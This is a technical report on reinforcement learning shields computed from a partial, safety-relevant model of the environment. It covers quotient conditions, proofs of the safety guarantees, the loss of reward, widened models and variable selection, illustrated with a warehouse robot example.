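# Building reinforcement learning shields from a model of only the safety-relevant dynamics

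## What a shield is and why it may need only part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward over time.

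Learning this way is risky where mistakes can cause serious harm. An agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and early in training it tries them more or less at random. A penalty for collisions has no effect until the agent has had some collisions. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the problem continues after the exploring phase, since an agent acting on its best current knowledge is still not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

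A shield restricts the agent, during training or use, to actions that are acceptably safe according to a model of the environment. It can do this without changing the agent's objective, whereas other methods for safe reinforcement learning reshape the reward or add a second cost.

### A warehouse as a Markov decision process

In an example warehouse with 30 places, a robot fetches parcels from 20 shelf positions while a forklift drives around the same floor. The state of this environment consists of the robot's place, the forklift's place, whether each shelf position holds a parcel, and whether the robot is loaded.

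The standard mathematical model for such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution $P(s,a)$ over next states, which depends only on the current state and action. In the warehouse, the actions are the robot's moves, and the probabilities account for how the forklift moves. Learning also requires a reward function, such as one that gives a positive reward for each delivered parcel and a small penalty for each step. The agent tries to maximise the expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

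At each step, the agent observes only the next state and reward that $P$ and the reward function produce, not their formulas. In most applications, nobody writes down the full model, which covers the whole environment, including task state and rewards.

A safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen. In the warehouse, the robot and the forklift must never occupy the same place at the same time. Researchers usually write such statements in linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences of states. This one is written $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{collision}$, which means that no collision occurs at any step. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition of a safety formula in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A formula is a safety formula if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning, called a "bad prefix",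 after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, a sequence with a collision at step 12 violates the formula whatever happens later. "The robot eventually delivers every parcel" is not a safety formula, because the robot could still deliver the parcels after any number of idle steps. With a fixed deadline it would be a safety formula, because no later delivery can make up for a missed deadline.

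Every safety formula has a matching finite automaton, a machine that reads the sequence step by step and reaches a marked state exactly when it has read a bad prefix. The automaton for "never collide" needs only two states, "no collision so far" and "collision", and it never leaves the second once it enters. A rule such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds" needs more states, because the automaton has to count the time since the valve opened. Pairing each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton reduces any safety specification to the requirement that the system never enter a pair whose automaton state is marked.

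### What the shield does at each step

A shield can go before or after the agent, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe both arrangements in the longer version of the paper that brought shields to reinforcement learning. A shield before the agent removes the actions that are unsafe in the current state, and the agent picks from the rest. A shield after the agent checks the action the agent picked and replaces it with a safe one only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with an agent that has finished training and does not take a list of permitted actions as input. In both, the shield should interfere as little as possible, so an agent that picks only safe actions behaves as it would without a shield.

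Here, an action can be "unsafe" even if the harm comes several steps later. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to start braking long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything wrong, so the shield must keep it out of every state from which going over is unavoidable. Finding those states means working out what can follow from each action several steps ahead, which requires a model of how the environment changes.

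The model also has to exist before training, because a shield must be right from the first step of training, when the agent has no data. The agent could only collect data on collisions by colliding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (the AAAI 2018 version), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach. They also argue that it is unavoidable, because if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, there is no other way to know which actions are permitted.

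This is a demanding requirement. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that even the safety-relevant part of the dynamics is seldom known in practice, and they estimate it from earlier data or a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the requirement differently, by assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It starts with a shield that may be cautious and refines it as the agent explores. Both approaches still need some prior knowledge or data, so it matters a good deal how much of the environment the model has to cover.

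### Leaving the parcels out

The robot and the forklift can each be in any of 30 places, which gives $30 \times 30 = 900$ combinations, 30 of which are collisions. The shelves multiply this by $2^{20}$, a little over a million, and the load multiplies it by 2. The full state space therefore has $900 \times 2^{20} \times 2$ states, about 1.9 billion.

Whether a collision has occurred depends only on the two positions. Suppose also that parcels do not affect how anything moves. Then two states that differ only in their parcels have the same collision risk for every action, and a shield computed on the full state space would repeat the same calculation about two million times. The shield needs only the 900 position pairs. They form the safety-relevant fragment, the part of the environment model that the shield uses. Changes to the parcels are part of the task dynamics, the changes in state that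 matter for reward, which the agent can learn by trial and error.

This imbalance is common because many tasks have rewards that can be collected only once. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give the example of a road that earns a reward only the first time the agent takes it. A model that includes rewards has to record whether the agent has already taken the road, which a model of collisions can leave out. Each one-time reward doubles the number of states, so a map with $E$ rewarded connections has $2^E$ reward configurations for every arrangement of the vehicles. For one Pac-Man maze, where the rewards are dots to eat, Jansen and colleagues estimate that the safety-relevant fragment has roughly $10^{12}$ states and the full MDP $10^{50}$.

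Other features can be left out for simpler reasons. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, and names the temperature and the drone's destination as things its shield could ignore. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) claims that computing the shield on only the safety-relevant part of the environment is what lets shielded reinforcement learning scale. That seems fair with respect to the number of states, because the exact calculations behind a shield have to cover every state that could matter, whereas a learning agent can generalise from the states it visits. The saving in modelling work may matter just as much in practice, since nobody has to describe deliveries, prices or deadlines to prevent a crash.

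### The first shields for reinforcement learning

Shields were first developed for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs. The shield corrects such a system's outputs at run time. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea for learning agents, and from the start their shield used only a partial description of the environment. They contrast this with two earlier methods that combined safety guarantees with learning. The computation needed to build their shield depends on the specification and on a very abstract version of the system, and parts of the state that are irrelevant to safety do not add to it.

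Their abstraction has two pieces. The first is a function that maps each full state to a label, dropping or merging details, which this report calls an abstraction map. The second is an automaton that specifies which sequences of labels and actions can occur. It must allow every sequence that the real environment can produce and may allow more, which makes it an over-approximation. It contains no probabilities. The shield computation treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any next label the automaton allows, and keeps only the actions after which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does.

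Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The agent's task is to use as little energy as possible.

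The abstraction has 100 states, one for each one-litre band of the water level, and its transitions follow from the flow limits. In one second, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, and stay the same or fall by up to 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater and any estimate of how much water people usually draw. The agent has to learn from its rewards which levels take little energy to maintain.

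The specification automaton uses six states to track recent valve settings, which the three-second rule requires. Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game with 602 states, which is six times 100 plus one state for failure and one for behaviour that the abstraction excludes. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above level 93. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4. Both numbers follow from looking three seconds ahead. A newly opened valve can let in 6 litres before it may close again, and the automaton treats any level above 99 as too full. The tank can lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may reopen, and any level below 1 is too empty.

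Computing this shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues then trained two standard learning algorithms on a simulated tank, with and without the shield. All four combinations reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones did so considerably sooner.

The tank's abstraction leaves out relatively little. It omits the reward and merges nearby water levels, but keeps the level itself, which matters for both safety and energy. Another experiment in the longer version, on the Atari game Seaquest, leaves out more. The agent steers a submarine and receives the whole screen as an image, while the shield receives only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers picked up. A variable can belong to both the task and the safety-relevant fragment, as the number of divers does here, because collecting divers is part of the task and one of the two rules forbids surfacing with enough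 oxygen and no divers on board.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents violations as long as the real environment does nothing that the abstraction rules out. If the tank's inflow reached 3 litres per second, which the abstraction rules out, the proof would no longer apply.

Assuming a worst-case opponent is often too pessimistic. Jansen and colleagues extended the idea to probabilistic environments by modelling the fragment as an MDP in which each adversary moves at random, with probabilities learned from observing it. For each action, they compute the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve afterwards. Their shield blocks the action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest action available in the same state.

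### Two versions of the warehouse

Whether the 900 position pairs are enough for the warehouse depends on what affects the robot's movement, which the floor plan does not show. In version A, neither the load nor the contents of the shelves affect how the robot or the forklift moves. The 900-state model then gives the same collision risks as the model with 1.9 billion states, because positions change in the same way in all the states it merges.

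In version B the load slows the robot down. An empty robot is exposed for one step at a crossing, and a loaded robot for two. The forklift arrives with probability 0.1 in each exposed step, so the collision risk is 0.1 when the robot crosses empty and $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ when it crosses loaded. A model that contains only positions has to assign both crossings the same risk.

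## When a partial model gives the same safety answers as the full one

The two versions of the warehouse differ in whether they meet a precise condition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state in their 2026 paper. The condition concerns the abstraction map $\alpha$, which takes each full state $s$ to a fragment state $\alpha(s)$. Their safety guarantee for shields built from fragments depends on this condition.

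### The quotient condition

Suppose that $\alpha$ merges two full states $s$ and $t$, so that $\alpha(s)=\alpha(t)$. Both states must have the same labels, meaning that any fact the safety specification mentions, such as "collision", is true in both or false in both. They must also have the same available actions. Finally, each action $a$ must have the same probability of leading to each fragment state $\xi'$ from both:

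$$\sum_{u:\,\alpha(u)=\xi'} P(s,a)(u) \;=\; \sum_{u:\,\alpha(u)=\xi'} P(t,a)(u).$$

The sums run over all full states $u$ that $\alpha$ merges into $\xi'$, so only the totals have to agree. The robot's next move may leave twelve parcels on the shelves in one case and three in the other, as long as each next position has the same probability in both cases.

When $\alpha$ simply drops some variables, the condition has a shorter form. Write the full state as $(x,y)$, where $x$ contains the variables that the fragment keeps and $y$ the omitted ones. Then the transition requirement is

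$$P(x' \mid x,y,a) = P(x' \mid x,a) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Given $x$ and the action, $y$ provides no further information about the next $x$. However, $x$ can affect $y$ in any way. For example, the robot's position may determine which parcel disappears from the shelves. The reward can also depend on $y$ in any way.

If the condition holds, the fragment is itself an MDP, called the quotient. If it fails, $P(x' \mid x,a)$ has no single value, because the chance of moving from $x$ to $x'$ depends on how often each value of $y$ occurs. That frequency depends on the agent's policy, which changes throughout training.

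Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the condition for robust MDPs. A robust MDP has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions for each state and action, and a guarantee must hold whichever of them an adversary picks at each step. The transition requirement becomes an equality between sets:

$$\{\mu\circ\alpha^{-1} : \mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)\} \;=\; \{\mu\circ\alpha^{-1} : \mu\in\mathcal{P}(t,a)\}.$$

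Here $\mu\circ\alpha^{-1}$ is the distribution over fragment states obtained by summing the probabilities $\mu$ gives to the full states in each merged group. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every set has one member.

Computer scientists call this relation probabilistic bisimulation. An equivalence relation is a probabilistic bisimulation if equivalent states have the same labels and, for each action, the same probability of moving into each equivalence class. For Markov chains, which have no actions, the corresponding property is lumpability, which means that the classes can serve as the states of a smaller chain. Reinforcement learning research often uses a stricter relation that also requires equal rewards, because its smaller models must preserve the best policy for the task. A shield's fragment can merge states with different rewards, which accounts for most of the saving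 in the warehouse.

The condition is sufficient for equal risks but not necessary. If the load affected only how far the robot skids after a collision, merged states would lead to different positions and break the condition. Their risks would still be equal, because the collision would already have violated the specification.

### Testing the two warehouses

In the warehouse, $x$ is the pair of positions and $y$ consists of the shelves and the load. The label "collision" depends only on $x$, and in version A the next $x$ depends only on the current $x$ and the robot's move, so the fragment passes the test.

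The requirement that merged states have the same available actions is easy to overlook. Suppose picking up a parcel were a separate action, available only at a shelf position that holds one. Merged states would then offer different actions and the fragment would fail this requirement, even though picking up a parcel poses no danger. The designer can fix this by making the action available everywhere and giving it no effect where there is nothing to pick up.

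In version B, a crossing counts as a single action that ends either in a collision or on the far side. The fragment merges the state of an empty robot about to cross with that of a loaded one. The probability of a collision is 0.1 for the empty robot and 0.19 for the loaded one, so the fragment cannot match the full model for both.

Adding the load to the fragment gives $900 \times 2 = 1{,}800$ states and the right risk for each crossing. But the condition then applies to the load too. If the robot becomes loaded whenever it reaches a shelf position that still holds a parcel, the next load depends on the shelves. To meet the condition exactly, the fragment would have to include the shelves, which would bring it back to 1.9 billion states. An exact quotient has to contain everything that influences its variables, directly or through other variables, so adding one variable can require adding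 many more.

### Why the condition is enough for safety

Consider an ordinary MDP with a set of unsafe states, and let $V_n(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps of $s$ that any policy can achieve. With no steps left, $V_0(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Unsafe states keep the value 1 for every $n$, and for all others

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \min_{a}\sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,V_n(s').$$

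Merged states have equal values at $n=0$ because their labels agree. Suppose they have equal values at some $n$. We can then group the sum by fragment state, as $\sum_{\xi'} P(\xi' \mid s,a)\,V_n(\xi')$, and the quotient condition makes every term the same for all merged states. The minimum is also the same because merged states have the same available actions. By induction, the values agree for every $n$, and therefore also in the limit, with no bound on the number of steps. For a specification with a larger automaton, the same argument works on pairs of a state and an automaton state, because the automaton reads only labels.

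A planner with access to the shelves therefore cannot achieve a lower collision risk in version A than one that has only the positions. This result concerns only the lowest achievable risk. A learning agent observes the parcels and chooses its actions to earn reward rather than to minimize risk, so a guarantee has to cover every way its choices might depend on what the shield leaves out.

Theorem 1 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues provides this guarantee. If a specification allows a violation with probability at most $p$, and a shield for it is computed from a finite quotient, then every policy that complies with the shield meets the specification in the full environment, whatever distributions the adversary picks. This holds even if the policy uses the whole history of full states, and even if the full state space is infinite, as long as the fragment is finite.

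The proof follows a number $b_t$, the violation budget, which limits the probability of a violation from step $t$ onwards. It starts at $p$. The shield permits a choice of action only if the expected next budget is at most $b_t$, even under the worst distribution in the quotient. Once a violation has occurred, the budget is 1. So $b_t$ never rises on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale. Let $\tau$ be the step of the first violation, or $n$ if none has occurred by step $n$. Then

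$$\Pr(\text{violation by step } n) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[b_\tau] \;\le\; b_0 = p.$$

The bound holds for every $n$, so the probability of ever violating the specification is also at most $p$.

The shield computes the expected next budget from the quotient, but the environment draws its next state from the full model. The quotient condition guarantees that the real next-state distribution, once its states are merged as in the quotient, is always one of the distributions in the quotient's set. The inequality therefore holds in every state of the full model, whether the shelves are full or empty.

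The theorem also guarantees that the agent always has at least one permitted choice, because no budget can fall below an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. The agent can carry out that choice because merged states have the same actions.

Ordinary MDPs allow a more intuitive explanation of why safety carries over. Under the quotient condition, the omitted variables can affect the next $x$ only through the agent's choice of action. For safety, an agent that looks at the shelves is therefore like one that randomizes its actions. A shield that keeps every agent within the limit, including those that randomize, also does so for agents that look at the shelves.

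### Why a safe shield can still lose reward

A shield could keep the robot safe by leaving it parked forever, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also ask how much reward is lost under a shield's restrictions. They call a shield approximately optimal if, for every safe policy in the full environment, some policy that complies with the shield earns at most slightly less reward.

Their Theorem 2 gives this result under an extra assumption called conditional determinism, which requires every history of fragment states and actions that can occur to correspond to exactly one history of full states. Pac-Man usually meets the assumption, because the maze starts with known coins and Pac-Man's path determines which ones remain. The warehouse meets it if the initial contents of the shelves are fixed, pick-ups always succeed and nobody restocks. If parcels arrive at random, the assumption fails because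 the same positions and moves are compatible with many different shelf contents.

A small example in version A shows what can go wrong. At the start of a shift, a parcel is waiting beyond a crossing. It is urgent with probability 0.5 and ordinary otherwise. The agent finds out which, then decides once whether to stay where it is, with no risk and no reward, or cross, with a collision risk of 0.1. Crossing earns 10 points for an urgent parcel and 1 point for an ordinary one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent earns these points even if there is a collision. The specification allows a collision with probability at most 0.05.

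The best safe policy crosses only for urgent parcels. Its collision probability is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, exactly the limit, and its expected return is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

Urgency does not affect how anything moves, so dropping it satisfies the quotient condition. The shield then has one fragment state for both kinds of parcel, with a budget of 0.05. Always crossing would use 0.1, so the shield lets the agent cross with probability at most 0.5, whichever parcel is waiting. The agent's best policy is to cross half the time, for an expected return of $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.75$. This is 45 per cent less than the achievable return, even though the shield has the correct risk for every action.

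The shield cannot safely be more permissive. If it let the agent cross with certainty every time it chose to, an agent that crossed for ordinary parcels as well as urgent ones would reach a risk of 0.1. Restricting crossings to urgent parcels would not guarantee safety either, because the risk depends on how common those parcels are. If 80 per cent of parcels were urgent, that policy would have a risk of 0.08, which is over the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues justify their assumption on the grounds that, without further knowledge of the full dynamics, it may be impossible to certify that the best safe policy is safe.

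Adding urgency to the fragment removes the loss. The agent can then assign a budget of 0.1 to the state with an urgent parcel and 0 to the state with an ordinary one, which averages 0.05. But the designer must then know the probability of an urgent parcel, which is part of the task dynamics that the fragment was meant to leave out. So a variable that doesn't affect movement can still affect how the agent should allocate a limited amount of risk.

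If the specification allows no risk, this problem does not arise. A policy with zero probability of violation can never take an action with positive risk, so a shield that permits every zero-risk action permits every safe policy. Merged states have the same zero-risk actions. Conditional determinism is also stronger than necessary in some cases with positive risk limits. For example, a randomly changing temperature that affects neither movement nor reward violates the assumption but does not leave the agent worse off.

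When the assumption does hold, the remaining loss comes from numerical error. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the risk bounds that the shield uses and the exact lowest risks, and let $\beta_0$, which must be below $p$, be the risk bound at the start. Theorem 2 uses the quantity

$$\epsilon = \frac{\delta}{\delta + p - \beta_0}.$$

If the total undiscounted return always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at most $2B\epsilon$. If each reward lies between $-Z$ and $Z$ and the agent discounts rewards by $\gamma$, the loss is at most $2Z\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For example, $\epsilon$ is about 0.024 when $p=0.05$, $\beta_0=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$. The proof starts from the desired safe policy, which may appear to need a budget of up to $p+\delta$ because of the error in the risks. To offset this, the agent switches to the safest known policy with probability $\epsilon$ at the first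 step. The average budget needed is then at most $(1-\epsilon)(p+\delta)+\epsilon\beta_0$, which equals $p$. If the risks are exact, $\delta$ is zero and so is the loss.

### Widening the model until merged states agree

A fragment that fails the quotient condition can still produce a safe shield if the designer replaces each distribution with a set of distributions. In version B, the fragment could allow any collision probability from 0.1 to 0.19 for a crossing. This range includes the probabilities for both loads, so the merged states can share one set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not state a result for this case, but the shield's safety follows from their Theorem 1.

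Let the real environment be an MDP with transition function $P$, and let $\alpha$ be any map whose merged states have the same labels and actions. For each fragment state $\xi$ and action $a$, choose a set $W(\xi,a)$ that contains the merged distribution $P(s,a)\circ\alpha^{-1}$ of every full state $s$ with $\alpha(s)=\xi$. Now define a robust MDP on the full states, with

$$\mathcal{P}'(s,a) = \{\mu : \mu\circ\alpha^{-1} \in W(\alpha(s),a)\}.$$

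The set $\mathcal{P}'(s,a)$ contains every distribution over full states that, after merging, belongs to $W(\alpha(s),a)$. Every distribution over fragment states comes from at least one distribution over full states, so merging the members of $\mathcal{P}'(s,a)$ gives exactly $W(\alpha(s),a)$. Since $W(\alpha(s),a)$ depends on $s$ only through $\alpha(s)$, the new robust MDP satisfies the quotient condition by construction.

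Theorem 1 therefore applies to the large robust MDP, so a shield computed from the sets $W$ keeps every compliant policy within the limit, whatever the adversary does. One possible adversary always picks the real distribution $P(s,a)$, which belongs to $\mathcal{P}'(s,a)$ because of how the designer chose $W$. Under that adversary the robust MDP is the real environment, so the shield is safe there too. The designer never has to write down the large robust MDP, which is used only in the proof.

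Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a shield remains safe when its probabilities are estimated from samples. In their version, the sets allow for sampling error, and the abstraction map already satisfies the condition. The over-approximation of Alshiekh and colleagues, which contains no probabilities, uses a related idea in an extreme form.

Widening the transitions does not resolve differences in labels or actions within a merged group. If some members are unsafe, the designer has to treat the whole group as unsafe. If the members have different actions, the shield can offer only the actions they all share, and there may be none.

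Widening makes the shield more cautious. It assumes the worst distribution in the set at every crossing, so it restricts an empty robot as much as a loaded one. If the robot crosses empty and comes back loaded, its real collision risk for the round trip is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.271$. The widened model uses a risk of 0.19 for both crossings, which gives $1 - 0.81^2 \approx 0.344$. The robot could therefore make the trip every time within a limit of 0.3, but the shield would sometimes stop it. If the lowest worst-case risk at the start exceeds the limit, the designer cannot build a shield for that limit.

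Some of the excess caution comes from combinations that cannot occur. The adversary chooses separately at each step, so it can treat the robot as loaded on the way out, before the robot has picked anything up. A designer could rule this out by linking the choices at different states, but then the sets would no longer be independent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that without some such independence, computing optimal robust policies is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

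More data does not close the gap between 0.1 and 0.19 either. Intervals that allow for sampling error shrink as the sample grows, but this gap reflects a real difference between loaded and empty robots. Widening also has no counterpart to Theorem 2, so these results give no bound on how much it reduces reward.

Version B is better handled by keeping the load in the fragment and widening the sets only where the shelves matter. This fragment has 1,800 states, and each crossing has its exact risk. At a shelf position, the sets allow the robot to leave either empty or loaded. The shield's risk for a round trip must therefore allow for a loaded return, which makes it 0.271. This figure is correct whenever the shelf holds a parcel, so the remaining caution has little effect on a robot whose job is fetching parcels. The fragment is also about a million times smaller than the exact model.

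### How far guarantees carry over to quotients

Researchers have disagreed on how much work it takes to extend a guarantee from the full model to a partial one. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) prove that their shield is safe and preserves optimality in a finite MDP with fully known dynamics. They remark that every definition "can be straightforwardly adapted" to a quotient that contains all the safety-relevant information. They use this adaptation for a Pac-Man maze, where the shield's model leaves out the coins.

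Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) also assume full knowledge of the MDP in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They expect that their framework can be extended to safety-relevant quotients, but they leave this to future work and write that it will need "a careful treatment of the guarantees".

Heck and colleagues prove that, even with the full model, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 there are MDPs in which no shield can be safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. This helps explain their caution. In their example, the environment moves the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and an action that leads to disaster, and the specification allows disaster with probability up to 0.5. A safe policy may therefore take the disastrous action in either state, but not in both. A shield that permits it in both is unsafe,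 and a shield that forbids it in one of them blocks a safe policy. During any single run the shield observes only one of the two states, so it cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other.

The shields with violation budgets avoid this result because the agent has to assign the budgets before the environment moves. It can give one state a budget of 1 and the other a budget of 0, or the reverse, and each safe policy complies with some such assignment. But if the two states differ only in an omitted variable, the fragment merges them into one state with one budget, and the agent can no longer treat the two cases differently, as happened with the urgent parcels.

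The same example shows that not all of the guarantees of Heck and colleagues hold on a quotient. One of their designs, the optimistic shield, adds up the extra risk the agent takes along a run, weighting the risk at each step by the probability of reaching that step. It intervenes when the total exceeds the extra risk the specification allows. With the full model, this shield never blocks a safe policy. For an urgent parcel, it multiplies the crossing risk of 0.1 by the 0.5 probability that the parcel is urgent, gets 0.05, and lets the agent cross. On the fragment, the agent reaches the merged state with probability 1, so the total is 0.1 and the shield blocks the best safe policy.

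Heck and colleagues' safety guarantees are more robust. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that keep every agent within the limit, and the comparison with private dice applies to these shields in the same way, provided the quotient condition holds.

The word "straightforward" is fair for safety, because Theorem 1 requires only the quotient condition. It is too strong for reward, because Theorem 2 also requires conditional determinism, and the urgent parcels example shows that this assumption cannot simply be dropped. The 2025 Pac-Man experiment seems to satisfy the assumption, since the maze has a coin in every position and Pac-Man's path therefore determines which coins are left.

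The 2026 theorems assume the quotient condition and do not prove it for any particular fragment, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build it into their definition of an abstraction. Their procedure for learning the probabilities does not test the condition either. They note that a simulator of the fragment alone can supply the samples, but sampling from a simulator without a load cannot test whether the load matters. In their experiments, they learn the sets with an overall confidence of 95 per cent, which covers errors from limited sampling. In version B, the position pairs have no true transition probabilities for those sets to contain, so the 95 per cent would not apply.

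## How the safety-relevant variables are chosen

A theorem about quotients applies only after someone has chosen an abstraction map, and it doesn't show how to choose one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take the map as given. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns probabilities during training but starts from a fixed set of states and possible transitions. In practice, the designer usually decides what the fragment contains before any algorithm runs.

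### Positions in the model, rewards on tokens

Jansen and colleagues describe a way to make this decision by hand. The designer first draws an arena, a directed graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are the possible moves between them. The learning agent and each adversary occupy one node at a time. A token function then marks each edge with 1 or 0. An agent that takes an edge marked 1 earns a reward, and the token may then switch off. For a taxi, a token might mark a place where a passenger is waiting and disappear permanently once the taxi visits. For a robot that inspects factory machines, a token might mark a machine with a reported fault and impose a penalty for as long as the token remains.

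The fragment consists of every agent's node and a record of whose turn it is to move. The tokens contain all the reward information, so dropping them removes every reward configuration without any analysis. In the example warehouse, the arena has 30 nodes and parcels are represented as tokens, so dropping the tokens leaves 900 position pairs plus the record of turns.

Choosing the safety-relevant variables takes a good deal of domain knowledge. The designer must know which combinations of positions are dangerous and have a model of how adversaries move. In this scheme, an adversary's movement depends only on its own node and on roughly where the agent is relative to it. Above all, the designer must know that tokens do not affect movement, because an arena's edges are fixed and cannot depend on tokens. Splitting each node into an empty and a loaded copy would not get around this in version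 B. The robot can go from "empty at shelf 7" to "loaded at shelf 7" only while shelf 7 holds a parcel, so that edge would still depend on a token.

Jansen and colleagues' own warehouse experiment has a variable of this kind. Forklifts fetch packages from shelves and deliver them to an exit. The learning agent observes five features, including whether it is loaded, but the shield's model contains only positions. Omitting the agent's load is correct if a loaded forklift moves like an empty one, and Jansen and colleagues mention no difference. Omitting the other forklifts' loads is more doubtful. A loaded forklift presumably heads for the exit and an empty one for the shelves, so its load would help to predict its next move. Without the load, the behaviour model has to average over the two cases. Jansen and colleagues do not report how much this changes the computed risks.

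### Following dependencies back from the specification

If someone has written down the environment's transition rules, a program can choose the variables. Hardware engineers have long done this in model checking, the automated checking of a model against a specification. The technique is called cone-of-influence reduction. In *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999) described it as already well known and thought that several people had discovered it independently.

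For each variable $x$, let $\mathrm{dep}(x)$ be the set of variables that the rule for the next value of $x$ uses. The program starts with the set $K_0$ of variables that the specification mentions and repeatedly computes

$$K_{i+1} = K_i \cup \bigcup_{x \in K_i} \mathrm{dep}(x).$$

The procedure stops when a round adds no new variables, and it discards every variable outside the final set. In an example from Biere and colleagues, five bits form a chain in which each bit after the first copies the previous one. A specification about the fourth bit also depends on the first three, so only the fifth can be discarded.

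The final set $K$ satisfies the transition part of the quotient condition. Each next value has the form $x_i' = f_i(x_{\mathrm{dep}(i)}, a, w)$, where $w$ is a random draw whose distribution does not depend on the state. For every variable in $K$, $f_i$ uses only variables in $K$, the action and $w$, so the distribution of the next values in $K$ depends only on their current values and the action. The labels agree because the program started from the variables in the specification. For a shield, the designer must also include in $K_0$ any variables that determine which actions are available.

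In version A of the warehouse, the program stops immediately with the two positions. In version B it continues:

| Round | Variables added | Reason | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The two positions | The specification mentions collisions | 900 |
| 1 | Load | It determines how long a crossing exposes the robot | 1,800 |
| 2 | 20 shelf bits | They determine whether a pick-up succeeds | 1,887,436,800 |
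| 3 | None | The shelves depend only on variables already in the set | 1,887,436,800 |

The program doesn't distinguish weak effects from strong ones, so it would add the same 20 shelf bits even if the load lengthened a crossing by only a millisecond.

The savings on real circuits vary a lot. Biere and colleagues applied the reduction to five control circuits from a PowerPC processor. It shrank one circuit from 371 latches (one-bit memory cells) to 77, but another only from 209 to 150. The savings also depend on the specification. A circuit with 265 latches needed 113 of them for two of its specifications and only 23 for a third.

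The choice of variables also depends on how the program reads the rules. In the rule "if shelf 7 holds a parcel, set the load to 1", the assigned value is the constant 1, so a program that looks only at assigned values misses the shelf. *Syntactic Abstraction of B Models to Generate Tests* (2010), which concerns models in the specification language B, warns that this kind of search can select too few variables and produce a model that allows too many behaviours. Adding every variable that appears in a condition can select too many. If a rule sets $x$ to the same value whether $y$ is true or false, $y$ appears in the conditions but has no effect on $x$. The paper proposes working out the condition under which a variable changes, simplifying it, and keeping only the variables that remain.

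Even a careful reading treats each variable as either relevant or irrelevant throughout the model, although its relevance can depend on the situation. Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues point out that a program with several threads may use a result when the threads take turns in one order and ignore it when they take turns in another. Similarly, a parcel's presence matters only if the robot can reach the parcel's shelf and then a crossing within the horizon, the number of future steps over which the shield computes risk.

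Biere and colleagues use a bounded version of the reduction, which keeps a variable only at the steps from which its value can still affect the specification. In version B, the risk over one step depends on the current positions and load. The risk over two steps also depends on the shelves, because a pick-up in the first step changes the robot's exposure in the second. Across the PowerPC specifications, the bounded reduction produced formulas with 43 per cent fewer literals than the ordinary one at one step, but only 8 per cent fewer at ten. Jansen and colleagues' shields look ten steps ahead, so they would gain little from the bounded reduction if a similar pattern held.

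### Stopping before the shelves

The designer can also stop adding variables early and let the environment choose the values of the missing ones. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe an early form of this idea, Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. It keeps some variables that are close to the specification in the dependency graph and lets all the others take any value at any step. A safety property that holds with those variables unconstrained also holds in the real system.

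In version B, the best place to stop is between the load and the shelves. The shield then assumes the worse outcome for each pick-up, whether that is success or failure. This gives the widened fragment with 1,800 states from the previous section.

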